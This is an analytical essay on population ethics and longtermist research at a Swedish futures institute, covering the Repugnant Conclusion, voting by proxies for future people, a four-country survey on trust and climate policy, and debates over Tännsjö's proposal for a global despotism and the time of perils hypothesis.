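An appendix gives a new argument for total utilitarianism, based on the proposal that *g* should be smooth, meaning that all its derivatives are continuous. In the proof version on the institute's website, the authors infer that *g* must then be a polynomial, so that if it equals *n* within the limit, it equals *n* everywhere. This is mistaken, because a smooth function can follow a straight line for a while and then level off. The argument needs the stronger assumption that *g* is analytic, which means roughly that its behaviour on any stretch fixes it everywhere. It is harder to see why a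 theory of value should have that property.

Budolfson and Spears have also questioned whether avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is a fair test of a theory. Their broader test includes cases in which some people exist whatever one chooses. Suppose ten billion people will have a welfare of −100 regardless. Adding ten billion people at +100 brings the average to zero, but adding slightly more than a trillion at +1 brings it just above zero, so even average utilitarianism prefers the larger group. Budolfson and Spears conclude that the test cannot disqualify any of the commonly discussed theories of this kind, because they all fail it. That conclusion helps Tännsjö, unlike that of Arrhenius, who accepts the result but concludes that the broader test is too strict.

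Budolfson and Spears (2022) return to the question in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. Arrhenius, Bykvist, Campbell and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns edited the handbook, which covers the theory of population ethics and its uses in policy. It includes Arrhenius's chapter on paradoxes that do not rely on transitivity. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, work on the book began before the Climate Ethics programme, but programme members wrote a large part of it.

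### Giving future people a vote

Arrhenius found another way to reach the Repugnant Conclusion, through democratic theory. His paper is the first in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), a volume of the programme's working papers. The paper starts from the all-affected principle, which is roughly that everyone affected by a decision should have influence over it. Today's decisions affect future people, who cannot vote, so Arrhenius imagines that each possible future person has a guardian angel who votes only in that person's interest.

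He assumes that interests are a matter of welfare, that welfare can be measured on a scale that allows comparisons between people, and that each vote counts in proportion to what the voter has at stake. The stake is the difference in welfare for someone who would exist in both outcomes, and their whole welfare for someone who would exist in only one. In the second case, the angel votes for the outcome in which the person exists if their welfare there is positive and against it if negative.

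Suppose the choice is between ten billion people at welfare level 100 and slightly more than a trillion different people at level 1. The first group's angels have 100 votes each, one trillion in all. The second group's angels have only one vote each, but there are more than a trillion of them, so they win. In general, the margin of victory equals the difference in total welfare, so weighted majority rule ranks any two outcomes just as total utilitarianism does. Present people can lose badly in such a vote if there are enough possible people to outvote them.

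Arrhenius leaves open whether this counts against the voting scheme or in favour of the Repugnant Conclusion. It seems to be weak support for the conclusion, because if possible people have votes in proportion to their welfare at stake, counting votes is adding up welfare. Someone who doubts that welfare should be added up across possible people will doubt the voting rule for the same reason.

The result also depends on the idea that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, which "Valuing future lives" had set out to examine. If that idea is false, people who would exist in only one of the outcomes have nothing at stake, and only the welfare of those who exist in both counts. This blocks the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also leaves the angel of someone who would live in agony with no reason to vote against that life.

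Arrhenius also doubts that welfare is always the right measure of a person's stake in a decision. A person may be deeply upset by what other people read or do in bed, and still have no claim to a say in it. A veto or a right to be heard may sometimes be more suitable than a weighted vote.

Tännsjö had already discussed the all-affected principle in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007). He argues there that people today cannot affect those who live several generations later, apart from close descendants. The principle therefore doesn't require anyone to include them, and he thinks moral decisions about the future call for a different conception of democracy. On that view, most of the guardian angels would have nothing to vote on, so Tännsjö has reason to reject this argument for the Repugnant Conclusion even though he accepts the conclusion itself.

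### The survey in four countries

Future people cannot vote, so in practice their interests depend on what present voters will support. In 2019 the programme surveyed 1,084 people in Sweden, 1,298 in Spain, 1,176 in South Korea and 1,165 in China. In *Governing for Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) asked how often respondents thought about people not yet born, how much they cared about those people's quality of life, and whether they would accept a lower standard of living for their sake. Each respondent also rated one policy that would cost people now and benefit people later, by reducing either global warming or the national debt.

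Most respondents cared at least moderately about future people. The share answering 5 or more on a 0–10 scale was 54% in South Korea, 74% in Sweden, 83% in Spain and 95% in China. But support for the policies depended more on trust in the national parliament or congress than on concern for future people. The table shows the change in each answer, in points on a 0–10 scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in concern or trust.

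| Answer | Concern for future people | Political trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support for the policy | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Confidence that it will help future people | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Willingness to accept a lower standard of living | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Trust seems to affect support mainly through people's confidence that policies will achieve their aims, while concern is the stronger predictor of their willingness to make a sacrifice. When Fairbrother and colleagues accounted for confidence and willingness, the link between trust and support shrank by about 70%.

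In an experiment within the survey, some respondents rated the benefits if the government reduced warming or debt, and others rated the benefits if it merely said it was introducing policies to do so. The second wording lowered confidence by about 0.6 points on average, though not in China. Mentioning a tax increase lowered support for a policy by 0.8 points.

Economists often give less weight to benefits for future people because they expect them to be richer. But in the survey, respondents who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices. The programme's final report also says that people don't discount future well-being as such. The survey doesn't establish this, because it didn't ask people to compare equal benefits at different dates.

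The main results are correlations, so they don't prove that raising trust would raise support. The samples came from online panels, had too many highly educated respondents and left out older people. Some respondents may have given answers they thought would look good, and some in China may have been reluctant to admit distrust. But trust was the stronger predictor of support in all four countries, so the finding doesn't depend on China. No question was about how many people should exist, so the survey doesn't measure public opinion on the Repugnant Conclusion.

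A later study, *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* (Fairbrother 2024), separates two parts of political trust, the belief that politicians are competent and the belief that they are honest. It uses data from four European countries, including Sweden and Spain, to relate each belief to support for climate policy.

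## Human extinction and the case for world government

### Links with longtermism and the Mimir Center

The institute's work on future people brought it into contact with researchers who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a drastic, irreversible loss of humanity's potential. Many of them are longtermists, who think that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions. According to the institute's 2021 report, the philosopher Hilary Greaves was both a member of its Climate Ethics programme and director of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Her paper "The Case for Longtermism" led the programme to ask whether standard cost-benefit analyses understate the damage from climate change by ignoring losses long after 2100. Joe Roussos, a postdoc in the programme, began a project on this question and on the foundations of longtermism, with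 half a million kronor from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

Krister Bykvist wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who have done much to popularise longtermism. The book is about how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. For instance, someone unsure whether adding happy lives makes the world better still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

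In 2023 the institute started a research centre on such subjects, with funding through Effective Giving, another adviser to donors. The centre's topics include outer space, social collapse, relations between humans and animals, and planning under great uncertainty, according to the institute's *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research*. In June 2024 the Mimir Center sent a delegation to a workshop in Hong Kong at the invitation of a university centre on catastrophic risk, as Ingdahl reported in *AI-etik, panspermi och okända okändheter* (2024).

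Roussos now leads the Mimir Center, succeeding the philosopher Karim Jebari. Its other members are Jebari, Arrhenius, Tim Campbell, Julia Mosquera, Orri Stefánsson, Andrea Asker, Emma Engström and Anders Sandberg. Sandberg previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Tännsjö is not a member, and none of the institute's recorded links with longtermists involves him.

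The Center's listed period ended in 2025, but the Center may not have closed. Jebari writes in his staff profile, *Karim Jebari*, that he "recently led" it and is still developing an educational board game for policymakers within it. The Institute for Futures Studies labels the Climate Ethics programme "completed" on its website, but not the Mimir Center. Six of the Center's nine researchers also belong to a newer center at the institute, which studies the social consequences of emerging technologies. Arrhenius leads the newer center with the sociologist Pontus Strimling, according to the institute's *PRESCIENT*, and Tännsjö is not on its list of researchers either.

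### Whether extinction would be bad

Most people who work on existential risk assume that extinction would be a disaster. But at a seminar at the institute in April 2019, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp argued in *Pessimism about the Future* (2019) that it is "not unreasonable to believe that extinction would be good overall", meaning the extinction of all sentient beings, not only humans. Crisp claims only that this belief is reasonable, which leaves open whether it is true. If he is right, one of the main reasons for trying to prevent extinction is open to reasonable doubt.

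Tännsjö considers premature extinction the worst thing that could happen. In "Who Cares?" he answers pessimists with an evolutionary argument. Happy creatures want to go on living, which helps them survive, so he expects a typical human life to contain somewhat more happiness than unhappiness. He describes people as having their heads "just above the water". One could object that a false belief that life is good would keep people going equally well. He replies that the easiest way for evolution to produce the belief was to make it true, and that people can hardly be mistaken about how happy they feel at a given moment.

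This conjecture is reasonable but leaves little room for error. Tännsjö concedes that his reply fails if unhappiness matters much more than happiness, as a prioritarian might hold. The reply also does less to answer Crisp's claim about other sentient beings, because many animals die soon after birth, and natural selection could not have made their lives happy by making the survivors want to live.

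The second view Tännsjö attacks, which he calls actualism, is that only people who exist at some time count morally. An actualist can say that there will be a last generation whatever anyone does, so what matters is that it has a good end rather than a late one. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once told Tännsjö that for this reason the extinction of humanity was a "pipa snus", a trifle.

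Tännsjö's best objection is that actualism permits creating a population with lives barely worth living when one could have created a different population of the same size with wonderful lives. He also describes a paradox in which one must create either Anna or Bo, and both would be equally miserable. If one creates Anna, she has a complaint and Bo, who never exists, does not count, so one should have created Bo. If one creates Bo, by the same reasoning one should have created Anna.

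These are good objections to actualism, but rejecting it doesn't commit anyone to thinking extinction is terrible. One could hold that people have no reason to create new lives, but that if they do, they should make those lives as good as possible. That view gives the right answer about the two populations, and it still implies that a childless, happy end would be neither better nor worse than humanity continuing.

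Tännsjö disagrees with deep ecologists, who value species as such. He says that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves. If a happier species that needed fewer resources replaced humans, he would not regret the loss of the human species. He wants as many happy beings as possible to exist for as long as possible, and he defends human survival because humans are the obvious candidates.

He then uses the Repugnant Conclusion, which he accepts, to argue that humanity's survival is important. If humanity continued with equally large generations at a welfare of 1, its total welfare would match that of a single last generation at 100 after 100 generations and exceed it with the next. Tännsjö finds the longer future clearly better, and spreading people over time makes the conclusion easier to accept. But part of the comparison's appeal comes from other things people value about humanity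 continuing, such as having descendants, and his theory gives these no weight of their own.

Tännsjö also criticises Ord for resting the case on humanity's lost potential. He thinks the case should rest on what would have happened if humanity had survived, not the best that could have happened. This makes his position easier to challenge than Ord's, because it depends on a forecast that future lives would be good. By 2025 he had become more optimistic, writing in Filosofisk tidskrift that most people in the future, if there is one, will mostly have lives well worth living.

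### The argument for a global despotism

In a 2008 book, Tännsjö argued for turning the United Nations into a global democracy gradually and peacefully. This was fairly conventional, since modern supporters of world government have generally favoured gradual reform of global institutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. He reconsidered his position in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (Tännsjö 2019) and set out his new view at length in *From Despotism to Democracy* (Tännsjö 2023), which appeared in Swedish as *Från despoti till demokrati* (Tännsjö 2024).

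The argument starts from the threats of nuclear war and global heating. In one example, Tännsjö assumes a constant 10% chance of nuclear war each year, which gives a 65% chance of war within ten years. The 10% figure looks too high. At that rate, the world would have had only about one chance in 2,700 of getting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 2024 without a nuclear war. He could reply that the danger is greater now. His main point also doesn't depend on the 10% figure, since even at 1% a year, war is more likely than not within a century.

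Next, he argues that sovereign states cannot stop global heating, because they face a tragedy of the commons. Suppose there are 100 equal states, and each loses 10 by cutting its emissions but creates a benefit of 100, spread evenly over all of them. A state that cuts loses 10 and gets 1 back, so it does better by continuing to emit, whatever the others do. But if all of them cut, each loses 10 and gains 100.

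A reviewer of "Who Cares?" suggested that a country as rich as the United States might gain enough from a stable climate to pay for the solution alone. Tännsjö accepts the logic but doubts that it could work in practice. The Americans would have to buy and close fossil fuel companies worldwide and then police the agreements, which comes close to conquest. A simpler objection is that the tragedy of the commons arises only while cutting emissions is costly. A state for which clean energy is cheaper than coal gains by switching even if no other state does. Tännsjö replies to such proposals that building a new energy system takes too long and causes emissions of its own.

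A world government, by contrast, could order everyone to leave the carbon in the ground, and its monopoly on force would end wars between states. Ideally it would be democratic, but Tännsjö no longer believes that a global democracy can emerge in time, so he hopes for an enlightened despotism. It would be despotic because it would rule the world as a sovereign, and enlightened because it would find the means to deal with the threats. Existing democracies would lose their sovereignty but could still govern local affairs, and he admits that local dictatorships could do the same.

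In the abstract of a seminar at the University of Oslo, Tännsjö adds that global heating differs from other existential threats because it has a timeline, with a last point at which political action is still possible. He thinks a slow and visible crisis might make people accept a despotic world government they would otherwise resist. Once that government has saved humanity, he argues, a popular movement should replace it with a global democracy, since most national democracies also began as despotisms. If the plan fails and only one habitable country is left, Tännsjö thinks its people may close the borders and let refugees die outside, provided this is the only way for humanity to continue.

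Tännsjö's attitude to the plan has changed. In the preface to the Swedish edition, he wrote that he only hoped for the despotism and had no programme for establishing it, because nobody can plan a successful revolution. A year later, in Filosofisk tidskrift, he wrote that people should make every effort to bring it about. This much stronger claim needs evidence that trying would do more good than harm.

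### The objections of 2025

Contributors to the symposium in Filosofisk tidskrift questioned several parts of the argument. Emil Andersson, a former postdoc in the Climate Ethics programme, criticised the role of hope. Tännsjö accepts that people can hope for unlikely things, so Andersson argued that the improbability of an agreement between states is no reason to stop hoping for one. Tännsjö needs to show that a despotism is much more likely, and Andersson could not find that argument in the book. Someone would have to take control of all the world's nuclear arsenals, and much could go wrong.

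Tännsjö replies that a small conspiracy of well-placed people would not be caught in a tragedy of the commons. They could coordinate and act for the common good in a crisis, with crowds in the streets and a silent majority ready to approve. Even if the conspirators might cooperate in this way, the reply doesn't explain how they would disarm states that did not want to join. Tännsjö grants that the attempt could set off the nuclear war it is meant to prevent. Since he regards extinction as the worst possible outcome, that risk should count heavily against the attempt, but he gives no estimate of it.

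The political theorist Eva Erman proposed a federation of strong, mostly democratic states instead. She considered this more likely and more attractive than a despotism, and at least as stable, since despots have rarely ruled for the common good and their deaths have often led to war. Tännsjö keeps the option open, but he doubts that the great powers could coordinate and mentions Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On the record of despots, he points out that humanity made almost all of its achievements under despotic rule. He gives the example of the American founding fathers, who seized power with good intentions and created a state that eventually became a liberal democracy. This is a strange example, because they created a federation with divided powers, which is closer to Erman's proposal than to his.

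Lars Bergström, a philosopher and friend of Tännsjö's, doubted that the regime would solve the problems even if it came to power. The rulers might find that the solutions hurt their own interests, or they might disagree among themselves, and a collapse could end in civil war, as it did in Yugoslavia. Tännsjö answers the last point by citing the long-term decline in violence described by the psychologist Steven Pinker. But he also says that despotisms tend to degenerate, which is one of his reasons for wanting democracy later. This tendency is also a reason to doubt that the despotism would stay enlightened long enough, since he expects a world government to struggle with the consequences of global heating for centuries.

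Bergström also asked why a despot would need popular support, as the book assumes. Tännsjö replies that the regime would need advice and acceptance, and could get them from an assembly like the old Swedish parliament of the estates. At first the assembly would have no power to block decisions, but it might gain influence over time, which could be the beginning of a global democracy. Erman thought this link between despotism and democracy contrived, and asked what should happen if the despotism blocked democracy for good. Tännsjö says only that the transition would take a political struggle and that nothing guarantees it.

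In "Who Cares?" Tännsjö quotes Ord's warning that a single world authority could itself increase existential risk, by making totalitarianism global or locking in bad values. For a utilitarian, whether a permanent despotism is better or worse than extinction depends on whether life under it is good on balance. In a 2024 debate, the philosopher Åsa Wikforss told Tännsjö, perhaps as a joke, that she would rather be dead than live in a global despotism. He replies in Filosofisk tidskrift that nearly all human beings have lived under despots and that their lives were not in vain. That is a fair answer about past despotisms, but they all ended and had neighbours to which people could flee, so it may not apply to a permanent global one.

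Bergström pointed to the same weakness with another example. If utilitarian rulers became convinced that heating had gone too far and that the future would be terrible, they might decide to exterminate humanity to prevent the suffering. Tännsjö suspects that a pessimistic view of life lies behind this example, but he doesn't answer the objection. He can hardly call the reasoning mistaken, since a utilitarian who expects future suffering to exceed future happiness has no reason to want humanity to continue.

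Tännsjö claims that a world government could rely on an overlap between theories of distributive justice, because utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls would all favour helping the worst off. Andersson's other objection was that this overlap disappears once future generations are included. A utilitarian should invest for the many happy people to come, even at the expense of today's poor, whereas Rawls asks each generation to save only its fair share.

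Tännsjö answers that the theories disagree only in abstract examples. In practice, both sides would make the transition as easy as possible for the poor and pass some of the cost on to future people, who will probably be better off. He also finds it hard to see what more a utilitarian could do for future happiness than make sure that someone exists to enjoy it. But if ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> of them. Raising the chance of that future by even one in a million is worth 100 billion lives in expectation, ten times the number of people in any one century. A utilitarian government could therefore justify great sacrifices by the poor for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

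### The time of perils

That calculation assumes that humanity can last for a billion years once it survives the present dangers. Jebari and Adler (2025) examine this assumption in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Mimir Center. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk of extinction per unit of time is much higher now than in the past, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then fall permanently to a very low level. Few people dispute that the risk is higher now, but the philosopher David Thorstad has objected that the predicted fall is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have hardly argued for it.

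Without the fall, humanity's future is probably short. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stays the same each century, the chance of avoiding both for ten centuries is (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 16%, so the risk over 1,000 years is about 84%. Jebari and Adler call this extinction risk, although Ord's figure also includes a collapse that some people would survive.

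The value of reducing extinction risk now depends heavily on how long the risk will last. If it stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century adds one. If the risk instead lasts for only three centuries and then disappears for a billion years, removing this century's share raises the chance of surviving those three centuries from 58% to 69%, which is worth more than a million centuries in expectation. Extinction would be bad in either case, but preventing it outweighs nearly everything else only in the second.

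Jebari and Adler expect the fall because they think some world system of governance will probably emerge. They define this as a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles conflicts with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It would reduce the danger of a great-power war and of the arms races that lead powerful states to neglect safety. It would also help with problems that no state can solve alone. The risks they list are nuclear winter, severe warming, AI, bioweapons, pandemics, asteroids, and supervolcanoes.

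To show that such a system is likely, they draw on theories of international relations. Some realists, who explain states' behavior by their need for security, think nuclear weapons will force states to accept common control. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy to tie states together until war is practically impossible, as it is within the European Union. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee it. He guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years. The chance of a catastrophe before then is 31% at Ord's rate.

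Thorstad had considered world unity himself and was unconvinced. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a world government would have only about twenty times as much reason as the American government to care about human survival. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from changing states' situation, not from making leaders care more. This is a good reply, and it would hold even if the new institutions were no wiser than the old ones.

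The prediction itself is less secure. Jebari and Adler argue that the system will come within centuries rather than millennia, partly because trade grew from 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but fifty years is a short basis for such a forecast. The theories also differ on what would last. If Wendt is right that only a world state is stable, the loose union that liberals predict will break up, and the risk will rise again. Jebari and Adler concede that their argument may not support a future of a billion years, only survival for centuries and perhaps millennia after the perils. That is weaker than the permanent fall in risk that the hypothesis describes, and it is not enough to support the astronomical numbers.

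Jebari and Adler's system is much broader than Tännsjö's despotism. It could be a centralised world state, a voluntary union like the European one, or a federation of the kind Erman prefers. They expect it to develop over centuries, and they don't propose that anyone should seize power to create it. A despotism imposed by conspirators might not qualify, because states would have to accept its authority as legitimate. On Wendt's theory, such a despotism would also be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. But Jebari and Adler deal only with extinction, so they don't have to answer Ord's worry about a world government that keeps humanity alive under permanent tyranny.

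Tännsjö's two books on world government were available when the paper came out, but Jebari and Adler do not cite him. They do cite several other defenders of a world state, including the political theorists Luis Cabrera and Pavel Dufek.
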